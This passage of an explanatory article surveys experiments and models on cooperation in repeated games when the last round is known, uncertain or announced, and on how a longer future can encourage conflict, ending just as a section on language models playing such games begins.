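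The result depends on what kind of person Bob might be. Suppose a player might enjoy mutual cooperation more than exploiting a cooperative partner, rather than being committed to tit-for-tat. If each player thinks this may be true of the other, they can cooperate until the last few rounds, but they won't necessarily do so. If it can be true of only one of them, both defect throughout, because the player known to be selfish will defect in the last round and a player who enjoys *mutual* cooperation gains nothing by cooperating alone.

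Even if Ann knows that Bob is selfish, he will imitate tit-for-tat to try to deceive her as long as he isn't sure that she knows. She will then act as if he had deceived her, because doing so benefits her too.

Andreoni and Miller tested the model directly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it appeared to predict behaviour well. Participants knew the probability that their partner was a computer playing tit-for-tat, and they cooperated more when that probability was higher, as Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) note in *Facing the Grim Truth*.

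### Learning when to stop

If people cooperate only because they have not yet understood backward induction, they should defect earlier as they gain experience. Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker reported in 1986 that they do. Andreoni and Miller found that players defected later with experience. In their ten-round games, the average round of first defection rose from 1.5 in the first game to 5.5 in the last.

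Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) tried to explain the contradiction in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They reanalysed the choices of 340 participants in five earlier experiments and ran a new experiment in which most participants played 30 games, each time with a randomly chosen partner.

In experiments with a known last round, players learn two things at once. Beginners often switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice, most settle on a threshold strategy. They cooperate until a chosen round, or until somebody defects, and then defect for the rest of the game. This makes cooperation more common in the first rounds. Players also learn that they do better by defecting one round before their partner does, so they start defecting earlier. The average cooperation rate over all the games combines the two effects, and either can be larger.

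The new experiment had games of four and eight rounds and two sets of payoffs. In both sets, each player got 51 for mutual cooperation and 39 for mutual defection. In the "difficult" version, a lone defector got 87 and a lone cooperator got 5. In the "easy" version, these payoffs were 63 and 22. The second column of the table shows how confident a player must be that the partner will cooperate for grim trigger to be better than always defecting.

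| Game | Confidence needed | Round one, games 1–15 | Round one, games 16–30 | Last round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

Embrey and colleagues designed the two middle games to test a common explanation of why people cooperate more in longer games, which is that they cannot reason back through so many rounds. The difficult game is twice as long as the easy one but requires the same confidence. If the number of reasoning steps mattered in itself, people should have cooperated more in the longer game, but first-round cooperation did not differ significantly.

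Longer games seem to encourage cooperation mainly because they raise the gains from it without raising the risk. A player who uses grim trigger can be exploited only once, however many rounds the game has. With the payoffs in the running example, the confidence needed to cooperate falls from 20% in a four-round game to 6% in a ten-round game.

Cooperation did unravel from the end, but slowly. In the easy eight-round games, the round in which cooperation most often broke down, excluding round one, came about one round earlier for every ten games played. Average cooperation rose from 48% in the first game to 61% in the eighth, then fell to 52% by the thirtieth. An experimenter who stopped after eight games would have concluded that experience makes people more cooperative.

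Embrey and colleagues estimated how each participant learned, then used those estimates to simulate much longer experiments. In the easy eight-round game, more than 80% of the simulated players still cooperated in round one after 1,000 games, though the rate was falling slowly. In the other three games, cooperation soon fell below 10%. The payoffs caused most of this difference. When simulated players from the easy eight-round game played the difficult one instead, cooperation fell below 10% in fewer than 50 games.

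Removing the most cooperative players from these simulations made cooperation unravel faster, but the effect was limited, which suggests that the mechanism of Kreps and colleagues makes a limited contribution. A simpler reason for the slow decline is that players lose little by making mistakes in the easy eight-round game, so they have little reason to correct them, even if they could work out the right answer. By the end of the experiment, the best plan was to start defecting in round five or six, but many participants waited longer and lost little by it.

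### Guessing when a random game will end

The second departure is harder to isolate, because a player who defects in the middle of a game with a random ending may be punishing the partner or expecting the partner to defect. Duffy and colleagues removed both motives by replacing the partner with a computer that played grim trigger. They explained its strategy, tested participants' understanding of it, and displayed the computer's next move before each choice.

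Each participant played 24 games with six continuation probabilities (δ) between 0.1 and 0.7, which the screen displayed throughout. Mutual cooperation earned 75 points, mutual defection 30, lone defection 120 and lone cooperation 15. These payoffs put the cooperation threshold at 0.5, so the best policy was to cooperate in every round when δ was above 0.5 and defect in every round when it was below. Only 2 of 100 students and 1 of 149 online workers did this without a mistake.

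A player who starts by cooperating has no reason to stop, since the computer never defects first and the chance of another round never changes. Yet, other things equal, students were 12 percentage points less likely to cooperate in round three than in round one, and 19 points less likely in round four. Cooperation among the online workers did not clearly fall until round five.

Duffy and colleagues call this pattern "end-timing". A player who knew which round was the last would cooperate until then and defect in it, collecting 120 points without being punished. Some participants seem to have tried to guess the last round, as though the game became more likely to end the longer it went on, which is a form of the gambler's fallacy. The share of games in which students cooperated at first and then defected for good rose from 10% in the first half of the session to 14% in the second.

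Confusion alone does not explain the pattern. Among students who did well on a test of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, cooperation was 28 points lower in round four than in round one, while it fell much less among low scorers. However, the number of games in which a participant appeared to be timing the end did not rise with the test score.

Another 101 students played with continuation probabilities (δ) of up to 0.85. In games that lasted long enough, one student first defected in the round that matched the game's expected length, which was round three when δ was 0.67, round four when it was 0.75 and round five when it was 0.8. One game with a δ of 0.8 lasted 15 rounds, and the student earned 720 points in it instead of the 1,125 from steady cooperation.

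Across the whole group, the fall in cooperation from round to round was less clear. Some of the late defections were probably also mistakes, since about three-fifths of the students cooperated at least once after defecting, which can never increase their earnings against grim trigger. Duffy and colleagues inferred people's beliefs from their choices and did not ask them in each round how likely they thought another round was.

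Their interpretation may also help explain the decline in Dal Bó's random games, where few participants overestimated the average length. A person can know that a game lasts four rounds on average and still wrongly conclude at round four that it is about to end.

Past games can distort expectations too. Friederike Mengel, Ludovica Orlandi and Simon Weidenholzer reported in 2022 that people cooperate more after experiencing longer games. Players who know δ can learn nothing about the next game from the length of an earlier one. But chance alone gives people very different experiences. At a δ of 0.75, one player in 64 will have each of their first three games end after a single round, and may well come to think of such games as short.

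### The same probability in different forms

If people responded only to the stated probability, it should not matter how an experimenter puts it into practice. Fréchette and Yuksel tested this by creating a δ of 0.75 in four ways:

- In the standard version, the game had a 75% chance of continuing after each round, so it lasted four rounds on average.
- In the block version, the chance was the same, but players made four choices before learning whether the game had already ended. Choices made after the end did not count.
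- In the discounted version, players were certain of four rounds, in which each round's points were worth 25% less than those of the round before. After that, the game had a 75% chance of continuing each time.
- In the last version, the four discounted rounds led to a single final choice between the payoffs of grim trigger and those of always defecting.

Under standard assumptions, all four versions allow the same cooperation, but people cooperated most in the standard version. Their behaviour also depended more on earlier experience in that version than in the block and discounted versions. The block version has the same hazard as the standard one, so the difference must come from how players experience it. In the discounted version, players could expect seven rounds instead of four, yet more of them always defected and fewer used grim trigger.

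In the version with a single final choice, that choice has a good equilibrium and a bad one. In theory, the threat of the bad one could support cooperation in the earlier rounds, as the threat to sever relations does in the four-round example. But as participants gained experience, their final choices stopped depending on what had happened before, so they were not using the threat, and they played the earlier rounds much as they would play a finite game.

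### The hazard that players perceive

Stated probabilities still have a large effect. When the students played against the computer, their first-round cooperation rose from 10% when δ was 0.1 to 76% when it was 0.7. But players act on their own estimate of the chance of another round, and the stated probability matters only as far as it shapes that estimate.

Suppose a player in the die game has a partner who uses grim trigger. The player correctly puts the hazard at 25% in round one but raises that estimate by 10 percentage points each round. With the running payoffs, cooperation stops being worthwhile once the perceived hazard rises above 50%. The player therefore defects in round four, when the estimate reaches 55%, although the true hazard is still 25% and the partner's strategy hasn't changed.

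The mistake does more damage if the partner knows about it. A partner who understands the die, but expects this player to defect from round four whatever happens, has nothing to lose by defecting in round three. If the first player foresees that, they do better by defecting in round two, and the same reasoning then leads to defection in round one. One player's false belief about the end, once it is common knowledge, can therefore destroy cooperation as completely as a real last round.

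## What happens if the last round is recognised when it arrives?

In the die game, the players roll the die after each round, so they learn that a round was the last only after it ends. Suppose they instead roll it before each round, and a one means the coming round will be the last. They can't predict the end any better than before, and the game still lasts four rounds on average. But they now recognise the last round when it arrives, and both defect in it.

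This does not unravel cooperation in the earlier rounds, because a player who has not yet seen a one still doesn't know which round will be the last.

The cooperation threshold, δ*, doesn't change either. Let V be the total that a player expects before a roll if both cooperate in every round except an announced last one. With probability δ the coming round is not the last, and the player gets R and then faces the same prospects again. Otherwise the player gets P and the game ends. So

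V = δ(R + V) + (1 − δ)P,

which gives

V = [δR + (1 − δ)P]/(1 − δ).

A player who defects in a round that is not the last gets T now and P in every later round, for a total of T + P/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

R + V ≥ T + P/(1 − δ),

and this simplifies to the same condition as before:

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Recognising the last round has two effects that cancel out. Players stop cooperating in that round, but in every earlier round they know for certain that another will follow. In the die game, a player in one of those earlier rounds expects four more rounds instead of three, with cooperation in all but the last.

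If both players recognise the last round when it arrives, each loses R − P, or 2 points, whatever the value of δ. They lose more if they find out earlier, because both defect from then on.

| When both players learn which round is last | Expected total in the die game |
|---|---|
| After it | 12 |
| As it begins | 10 |
| One round earlier | 8.5 |
| Three rounds earlier | 6.5 |
| Before the game starts | 4 |

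In the middle three cases, δ* is still 0.5 until the news arrives, because a player who has not heard it always expects an average of three more rounds before it does. A short warning therefore does limited damage to cooperation, as long as nobody can predict when it will come.

### How people behave in an announced last round

Reuben and Suetens (2011), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, used announced last rounds to find out why people cooperate. A player who defects near the end of an ordinary repeated game may have been cooperating only for the sake of later rounds, or may be willing to cooperate to the end but expect the partner to stop. To separate these motives, they had one player in each pair move first and asked the second mover to choose a reply to each possible move, so that second movers didn't have to guess what their partner would do.

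The 180 participants, at Tilburg University, each played one game with one partner. After each round there was a 60% chance of another. In the main group of 30 pairs, participants chose both what to do if the current round was the last and what to do if it was not. The computer then revealed which case applied.

Each player earned 22 points if both cooperated and 15 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 33 and the cooperator 10. Reuben and Suetens chose these payoffs to put δ* at about 0.61, just above the actual δ of 0.60. They did this so that, as in games with a fixed end, selfish players would cooperate only if they thought that some partners reciprocate for reasons other than self-interest.

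| Cooperation in the main group | Continuing rounds | Last rounds |
|---|---|---|
| First movers | 56% | 19% |
| Second movers | 39% | 11% |
| Second movers, if the first mover cooperates | 48% | 21% |
| Second movers, if the first mover defects | 12% | 6% |

The gap between continuing and last rounds was already clear in round one, before anyone had experienced a defection. First movers were also right to be wary of the last round, since at the observed rates they could expect about 12.5 points from cooperating and about 16 from defecting.

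Reuben and Suetens sorted the second movers' choices into strategies. "Reputation building" means repaying cooperation in continuing rounds but always defecting in the last, while "strong reciprocity" means repaying it in the last round too.

| Second movers' strategy | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Always defect | 44% |
| Reputation building | 33% |
| Strong reciprocity | 6% |
| Always cooperate | 5% |
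| Other | 13% |

Reputation builders accounted for 57% of the second movers' cooperative actions and strong reciprocators for 14%. Most of the cooperation in this game therefore depended on there being more rounds to play.

Reputation building was a reasonable strategy. In continuing rounds, first movers cooperated 79% of the time if the second mover had cooperated in the previous round and 28% if not. On average, reputation building would have earned a second mover 48.0 points, and constant defection 48.1. Under simplifying assumptions, a selfish second mover should prefer reputation building if at least 2.8% of first movers are strong reciprocators. That figure is low partly because δ was so close to the threshold δ*. If δ were well below δ*, reputation building would be worthwhile only with many more reciprocators.

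The design also let Reuben and Suetens separate the causes of the endgame effect. Cooperation was 33 percentage points lower in last rounds than in continuing ones. They attribute 19 points to first movers who expected second movers to defect, 14 to second movers who had been cooperating for strategic reasons, and less than 1 to second movers reacting to the extra defections by first movers.

Asking people to plan for a last round might itself have prompted them to treat it differently. In two further groups of 30 pairs, the computer simply announced before each round whether it was the last. In one of these groups, the second movers also saw the first mover's actual choice before making their own. Cooperation was lower in announced last rounds than in other rounds in both groups (25% against 39%, and 20% against 42%), and behaviour didn't differ significantly from the main group's.

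Some of this may be habit. In *Instrumental Reciprocity as an Error*, Reuben and Suetens (2018) had 142 students play a game with one certain round and a 50% chance of a second, which everybody knew would be the last. They set the payoffs so that a second mover would earn the most by always defecting, whatever the first mover was likely to do. After practice, 19% of second movers' strategies still reciprocated cooperation in round one and defected in round two when this mistake reduced their earnings by as little as half a point, compared with 6% when it reduced them by at least 7.5 points. Some people seem to cooperate while there may be a future and stop when there is none, without working out whether the future is long enough to justify cooperating. Recognising the last round would strongly affect how these people behave, and the exact value of δ would matter much less.

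### Does the announcement affect earlier rounds?

Everybody in the 2011 experiment knew when they were in the last round, so it cannot show whether people would have cooperated more or less in earlier rounds without that knowledge. Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter made that comparison in a separate experiment with 132 students at New York University (*Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity*, 2011).

In each round, the computer offered each of two players a payment. One player's payment could be a loss, but the total was never negative. The payments took effect only if both players accepted, so accepting a loss was a favour to the partner, who might return it later. Games lasted at least six rounds and then had an 80% chance of continuing after each round. In some sessions, the computer announced the last round as it began.

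The next table shows how often participants accepted a loss when they had a new partner for each of their ten games.

| | Earlier rounds | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Last round announced | 19.4% | 11.2% |
| Last round not announced | 15.4% | 15.9% |

Participants were less likely to do favours in the last round only when they recognised it as the last. The drop was statistically significant, though they still accepted about one loss in nine when they could expect nothing in return.

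Participants who knew that the last round would be announced seem to have done more favours in the rounds before it. Cabral and colleagues predicted this, reasoning that these participants could be sure in each earlier round that another would follow. But that certainty should only make up for the favours lost in the last round, as in the derivation of δ*. The evidence is also shaky, because the 2011 draft gives two estimates of the difference from the same 2,268 choices, one significantly positive and the other close to zero. There is no sign that expecting the announcement reduced cooperation in the earlier rounds.

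Other participants kept the same partner for all ten games. They accepted 24% of losses in announced last rounds and 23% in earlier ones. A last round changes behaviour only if it also ends the relationship, and most of these last rounds were followed by another game with the same partner.

For 74% of participants, decisions depended only on the payment offered to them, not on the partner's payment or past favours. Cabral and colleagues take this as evidence that most people did favours in the hope of a return. In the published version, Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter (2014) keep that broad conclusion but find that past kindness also matters in a subtler way.

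### When the last round is worth much more

In these experiments, the last round was worth no more than the others. The calculations from here on are illustrations built on the running example, not results from the literature.

Suppose all the payoffs in the last round of the die game are K times the usual ones. If both players recognise the round when it arrives, both defect and get KP, whatever they did before. The round therefore adds the same amount to the payoff from every plan, and earlier cooperation is as easy to sustain as it was with ordinary stakes. But each player gets K(R − P) less than if both had cooperated in that round, or 200 points less when K = 100.

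If neither player can recognise the last round, they treat every round alike. Each is worth

m = δ + (1 − δ)K

ordinary rounds on average. With m in front of every payoff, the condition for cooperation is

mR/(1 − δ) ≥ mT + δmP/(1 − δ).

Both m and K cancel. In the die game with K = 100, m is 25.75. A player who defects gains 51.5 points on average and loses 154.5 in later rounds, the same one-to-three ratio as before. Players who never recognise the last round can therefore cooperate in it however high its stakes are.

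This depends on the benefit of mutual cooperation growing as fast as the temptation to defect. Suppose only the temptation grows, so that a lone defector in the last round gains 2K points over mutual cooperation while every other payoff stays the same. In the die game, defecting gains 2m points on average and loses 6, so cooperation fails once K exceeds 9. This would be the case in a contest where the winner takes a huge prize but peace is worth no more than usual.

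### How much suspicion can cooperation survive?

Players may suspect that the present round is the big one without being sure. Let μ be the probability they assign to this. Let W now be the value of continued cooperation, meaning the points a player would lose in later rounds by defecting in this round if this round turns out to be ordinary.

A defector gains K(T − R) if the round is decisive and T − R if it is not, and loses W only in the second case. Cooperating is at least as good when

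μK(T − R) + (1 − μ)(T − R) ≤ (1 − μ)W.

Dividing by (1 − μ)(T − R) and rearranging gives

μ/(1 − μ) ≤ [W/(T − R) − 1]/K.

The left-hand side is the odds that the round is decisive. The formula assumes that both players have the same suspicion, that the partner will cooperate, that a breach in an ordinary round ends cooperation for good, and that nobody can punish a breach in a decisive one. It also assumes that players care only about their average score. With T − R = 2, the highest tolerable μ is as follows.

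| Stakes (K) | W = 20 | W = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 10 | 47% | 91% |
| 100 | 8% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 9% |

With ordinary stakes and W = 20, the players can be 90% sure that this is the last round and still cooperate. If the stakes are a thousand times higher, even a 1% belief that this is the last round is slightly too high for them to cooperate.

K matters a great deal in the formula, but it cancelled out when players could not recognise the last round at all, because W then grew along with K. Any later round might be the decisive one, and the players expected to cooperate in it too. In the die game with K = 100, that makes W 206 points and the highest tolerable μ about 50%, well above the 25% chance that any given round is the last. A W of 20 fits players who count only on ten more ordinary rounds of cooperation, perhaps because they expect to recognise the decisive round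 when it comes and to defect in it. How much suspicion cooperation can survive today therefore depends partly on whether the players expect to cooperate in the decisive encounter.

### False alarms

Players who watch for the last round will sometimes think it has arrived when it has not, which can do damage even with ordinary stakes. Suppose an alarm sounds before half of all rounds. A round has a 75% chance of being the last if the alarm has sounded and 15% if it hasn't, so the overall hazard is 45%.

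Without an alarm, the players would always expect 1.2 further rounds, just above the minimum of one needed for cooperation, and could cooperate throughout. With an infallible alarm, they could cooperate in every round except the last. With this unreliable alarm, mutual cooperation fails in every round. When the alarm sounds, defecting gains a player 2 points and loses at most 1.1 on average, so both defect. That leaves only the quiet rounds for cooperation, and in a quiet round each player expects just 0.94 more of them, too few to deter defection.

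*Stochastic Discounting in Repeated Games* (Barlo and Ürgün, 2011) reports a related theorem, proved by Baye and Jansen in 1996, for games in which the weight of the future varies at random from round to round. The folk theorem still holds if players act before they learn the current round's weight. If they learn it first, they can no longer reach some of the outcomes at the edge of the usual range.

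High stakes make false alarms more dangerous because players will act on weaker evidence. Suppose each round has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the last, and the last round is worth 1,000 ordinary ones. Both players hear an alarm that always sounds before the last round, but also before one in ten of the others. When it sounds, there is only about a 1% chance that the round is the last.

How the players respond to an alarm depends on what they expect of each other. If both expect alarms to be ignored, they have about a thousand rounds of cooperation to lose. W is then about 2,000 points from ordinary rounds alone, and they can tolerate a μ of 50%. If both expect the first alarm to end cooperation for good, they can expect only about nine more quiet rounds. W falls to 18, the tolerable μ falls to 0.8%, and an alarm that raises μ to 1% makes them defect. Both expectations are self-fulfilling.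 In the second case, cooperation breaks down after about ten rounds, although the decisive round takes a thousand rounds to arrive on average.

The players can limit the damage by agreeing to excuse any defection during an alarm and to resume cooperation afterwards. If the alarm sounds in a tenth of rounds, they can still cooperate in the other nine-tenths. This works when both hear the same alarm. If each relies on private signs, either can defect whenever it is profitable and claim to have had an alarm.

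A false alarm also lets players show how they behave when they expect no more rounds. In *You always meet twice*, one person could send money to another, the experimenters tripled it, and the recipient decided how much to return. Some pairs knew that they would play twice. For others the second meeting was a surprise, so recipients who repaid trust the first time did so without expecting to play again. Senders rewarded this kind of repayment. Someone who doesn't take advantage of the other player in what they wrongly believe is the last round may therefore be trusted more afterwards.

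### When only one side recognises the moment

In the cases so far, either both players recognise the last round or neither does. If only one does, it defects while the other goes on cooperating. With K = 100, the last-round payoffs are as follows.

| Who recognises the last round | Player who is quicker to recognise it | Other player |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 300 | 300 |
| Both | 100 | 100 |
| Only the quicker player | 500 | 0 |

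This prospect can destroy cooperation in ordinary rounds if the stakes are high, whereas high stakes did not do so when both players or neither recognised the last round. Suppose everybody knows that one player in the die game will always recognise the last round and the other never will. If the slower player cooperates to the end, it gains an average of 6 points over constant defection in the ordinary rounds still to come, but it loses K points in the last round, where it gets nothing instead of KP. Allowing for the chance that the present round is already the last, the slower player should cooperate only if K is 3 or less. Above that, it does better to defect from the start, and the quicker player then has no reason to cooperate either.

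A player may suspect, without being certain, that its partner is quicker to recognise a decisive round. With W = 20 and K = 100, a player who is sure the partner will cooperate can tolerate a μ of 8%. If there is an even chance that the partner would recognise a decisive round and defect in it, the tolerable μ rises to 11%, because defecting gains only 1 point per unit of stakes against a defector, compared with 2 against a cooperator. But if a lone cooperator gets −5 instead of 0, defecting against a defector gains 6, and the tolerable μ falls to 4%. Fear of being the slower side therefore makes a player defect early when it would lose more by being caught unprepared than it would gain by catching the other unprepared.

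The quicker player would benefit from sharing what it sees. If K is 100 and the slower player refuses to cooperate, the quicker one expects 103 points from the whole game. If both could recognise the last round, each would expect 109. So the quicker player has good reason to promise a warning. But it would have to give that warning in the last round, when it gets 500 points for keeping quiet and only 100 for speaking up, and the slower player has no later round in which to punish a broken promise.

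## Can a longer future make conflict more likely?

In the calculations so far, both players start each round as strong as before, so a player who suffers a breach in an ordinary round can retaliate in the next. But a war may leave the loser unable to retaliate and the winner better off for as long as the game lasts. A higher continuation probability, δ, then raises the value of winning today, possibly by more than it raises the value of peace.

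Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, used this argument to explain wars that people usually blame on mistakes or irrationality. Rivals always have a short-run reason to settle peacefully. But if doing better than an opponent today also means doing better tomorrow, the rewards of victory compound, and a side that settles gives up its chance of a permanent advantage.

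### Fighting now to save on arms later

A two-period example, with figures from *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014), shows how this works. Two equally strong rivals dispute a territory that yields 100 points per period. Each spends 30 points on arms in each period that both remain in contention. If they settle, they split the 100 points equally. If they fight in period one, they destroy 30 points and the winner takes the other 70. In period two, the winner holds the whole territory and no longer needs arms, because the loser is out of contention.

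| Points for one rival | Period one | Period two |
|---|---|---|
| Settle | 20 | 20 |
| Fight and win | 40 | 100 |
| Fight and lose | −30 | 0 |
| Fight, on average | 5 | 50 |

On average, a rival that fights loses 15 points in period one and gains 30 in period two. If δ is the chance that period two happens, fighting is the better choice when δ is above 0.5. If the dispute can go on indefinitely, the rival gains 30 in every later period and the threshold falls to one third. Peace then requires the rivals to expect *at most* half a further period, whereas cooperation in the running prisoner's dilemma example requires them to expect *at least* one further round.

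Above the threshold, no division of the territory can prevent the fight. With two periods and a δ of 0.75, the rivals can together expect 70 points from peace and 85 from fighting, so peace can't give both sides as much as they expect from war. The shortfall arises because arms cost 60 points a period in peacetime and nothing after a victory.

The rivals would do better still if both disarmed and split the territory, for 50 points each in every period. But suppose one secretly keeps its arms, and an armed side always beats an unarmed one. In the indefinite version, the cheat gets 40 points at first and 100 in each later period. Compared with disarming, it loses 10 points at first and gains 50 in each later period, so cheating is the better choice if it expects more than 0.2 further periods on average. Because the victim cannot retaliate, a longer future makes disarmament harder to sustain.

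A lasting advantage is not enough to make evenly matched rivals fight. If the winner had to spend 60 points a period suppressing the loser, the two would average 20 points each per period after the war, the same as in peacetime, and the war would have destroyed 30 points with no gain in return. When δ is 0.75, fighting is worthwhile only if it cuts the rivals' combined spending on arms by more than 10 points a period.

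McBride and Skaperdas note that their result also holds when a rival drops out only after losing several smaller conflicts. Suppose each clash destroys 30 points, each side is equally likely to win it, and a side drops out when it is two clashes behind. With the same figures, the threshold for fighting rises from 0.33 to about 0.71, because the rivals must bear the losses from several clashes before either can stop arming.

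*Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996) found more waste in a related model when the players valued the future more, when their resources were larger or could grow faster, and when conflict was more effective. Rivals may also arm more heavily when the future matters more. In an extension of McBride and Skaperdas's model that lets the rivals choose how much to spend on arms, raising δ from 0.9 to 0.95 roughly doubles their spending if a fight destroys half the prize.

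### Holding out for better terms

A longer future can also delay cooperation when neither side can eliminate the other. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that states usually have to agree on the terms of cooperation before they can enforce them. There are many ways to write a trade or arms treaty, and the parties prefer different ones. The longer they expect the terms to last, the more each side gains by holding out for better ones.

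In his model, two states choose between two deals, and each holds out for the one it prefers until one of them gives way. Both bear the costs of having no agreement in the meantime. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under grim trigger. Let r be the yearly rate at which they discount the future, so that a low r means a long shadow of the future. If the better deal is worth D more per year than the worse one, the prize for holding out is D/r. In the equilibria with delay, neither state knows when the other will give way. If they do not agree at once, the expected wait is

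D/[r(1 + c₁ + c₂ − D)],

where c₁ and c₂ are the states' yearly costs of having no agreement, on a scale where the benefits of cooperation add up to 1.

In Fearon's example, D = 1, both costs are 5 and r is 10%. The states then agree within a year about 63% of the time, and the average wait is one year. The next table varies r and adds the assumption that a cheat gains 20 a year until the other side responds.

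| Yearly discount rate (r) | Longest response time at which the agreement holds | Average wait for an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1 years | 6 months |
| 10% | 2.2 years | 1 year |
| 5% | 4.5 years | 2 years |
| 2% | 11.2 years | 5 years |

Halving the discount rate doubles both figures. States that care more about the future can enforce an agreement even when breaches are harder to detect, but they take longer to reach one. By their own valuation, they lose no more from the longer wait, which takes away about 9% of the value of cooperation at every rate in the table. But an arms race that lasts five years instead of one leaves five times as long for an accident or a crisis to happen.

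The same logic implies that states agree sooner when the benefits of cooperation will soon run out. Central banks that want to steady a currency over the next few months have little reason to spend those months arguing about terms. Fearon sets aside the backward induction that a fixed end date would cause, because slight uncertainty about the date is enough to prevent it.

These are the model's least efficient equilibria, and in others one side may give way immediately. The model also allows only two deals. If the states can propose any compromise and know each other's costs, standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement at any discount rate. Some equilibria still involve long delays if the states do not know each other's costs, because a state shows that its costs are low by holding out. Fearon accepts that bargaining theory does not determine which outcome to expect.

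Some experimental evidence supports the idea that a side that can wait gets better terms. In *Patience Is Power*, Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024) randomly varied how long each round of disagreement delayed participants' payments, and found that patience is a significant source of bargaining power. This supports part of Fearon's mechanism but does not show that two patient sides take longer to agree.

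Case studies of negotiations also suggest that states often argue more about who will concede than about who might cheat. Robert Putnam and Nicholas Bayne, for instance, found little sign that fear of cheating hampered the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. But Fearon warns against concluding that enforcement is easy. States that expect an agreement to collapse have no reason to negotiate seriously, so studies of serious negotiations miss the cases where fear of cheating did the most harm.

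### Two experiments

A side may also fight because it expects to become weaker. *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011) tested this in a game where, in each round, player A offered player B a share of 1 point. B could accept, or reject the offer and start a lottery that took 0.2 points from each player. The winner received the full point in that round and every later one. B had a 70% chance of winning the lottery in round one but only a 30% chance from round two onwards.

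When δ is 0.7, rejecting the first offer is worth about 2.13 points to B. If B accepts, A will exploit its greater strength from round two and offer only 0.24 points a round. Even if A gives B the whole point in round one, B can expect only 1.56 points in total. A would gain by promising more generous offers later, but B has no reason to believe the promise. When δ is 0.3, rejecting is worth only 0.8 points, and A can prevent a rejection by offering 0.73 points in round one.

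Half of the 72 participants played with a δ of 0.3 and half with 0.7. They played with each possible partner once, then went through all the partners again.

| First-round offers rejected | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| All offers, first time through | 55% | 54% |
| All offers, second time through | 51% | 63% |
| Offers of at least 0.7, first time through | 24% | 43% |
| Offers of at least 0.7, second time through | 35% | 61% |

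Across offers of all sizes taken together, the longer future made no significant difference over the whole experiment, and the evidence for an effect was weak even the second time through. The effect was much clearer for generous offers. Much of the conflict in the shorter games, where δ was 0.3, had nothing to do with the future. One reason for the high rejection rate in those games is that participants offered too little, on average 0.56 the first time through and 0.63 the second.

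McBride and Skaperdas found a larger effect. They had 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, play the indefinite version of the territory game. Each player chose once per game between "split" and "flip", and if either chose "flip", the computer picked a winner at random. The continuation probabilities were among those in Dal Bó's prisoner's dilemma experiment, where people cooperated more when δ was higher.

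| Continuation probability (δ) | Average points from splitting | Average points from flipping | Players choosing "flip" | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Players almost never settled when the game was likely to continue, but the design made this result easy to get. When δ was above one third, a flip gave both players a higher average payoff, so they had a common interest in gambling. They could not disarm, punish a breach or change their minds in a later round. The experiment shows that people will take a destructive risk for a lasting gain, but not that real rivals face such favourable odds. Tingley's game is a harder test in this respect, because fighting always reduces the players' combined payoff.

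### When does a longer future favour peace?

A higher δ gives more weight to later rounds. This discourages defection in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player who defects gains now and loses later, but it encourages fighting in the territory game, where a player who fights loses now and gains later.

Many real conflicts probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose that defecting against a cooperator in the running example has a probability q of disabling the partner for good, after which the defector collects 5 points in every round. Otherwise both defect from then on, and a partner who is on guard cannot be disabled. The defector then averages 1 + 4q points in each later round, compared with 3 from continued cooperation. Cooperation can hold when

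2 ≤ (2 − 4q) × δ/(1 − δ).

| Chance that a breach disables the partner (q) | Lowest δ that supports cooperation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 or more | None |

When q, the probability that a successful breach is final, is below one half, a longer future still favours cooperation, though the players need a longer one than they would if no breach could be final. When q is above one half, each further round they expect makes defection more attractive. A forecast of how long the rivals will keep dealing with each other is therefore little help in predicting restraint without an estimate of q.

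For a longer future to cause conflict, the parties must also be unable to make binding agreements about their future power. In the territory game, an enforceable limit on arms would remove the reason to fight, but a payment from one side to the other would not. In Tingley's game, a payment could be enough. When δ is 0.7, B needs about 0.57 points more in round one than the whole resource provides. If A could borrow that amount and pay it immediately, both would expect more than from the lottery. Tingley also cites Chadefaux's result that players who can bargain over the distribution of power can avoid this kind of war.

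McBride and Skaperdas assume that rivals cannot agree to disarm, and defend this assumption by pointing out that almost no states have ever disarmed completely. They accept that the threat of future punishment might create enough trust for disarmament, but doubt that it often does. They expect people who value the future more to invest more in courts and other institutions that can enforce long-term agreements. A longer future could therefore encourage conflict while such institutions are missing, but also give rivals a stronger reason to build them.

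There is little evidence from actual wars, partly because researchers have no good way to measure how much leaders value the future. The First World War can support both arguments. Robert Axelrod argued that units facing each other for long periods in the trenches became more cooperative. Their governments, however, kept fighting long after the costs were obvious, and McBride and Skaperdas suggest that each side hoped for lasting dominance. A unit that broke a local truce could expect retaliation from the same enemy soldiers the next day, but a government that won the war might not have to fear its enemy for decades.

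## How do language models behave when the end is uncertain?

A language model, the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, plays a repeated game by reading a written description of it and replying with a move. In most experiments so far, models have cooperated readily whether or not they knew which round was the last. Only some responded to the stated chance of another round, and changing the wording of the instructions sometimes had a larger effect than changing that chance.

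### Five models and a stated hazard

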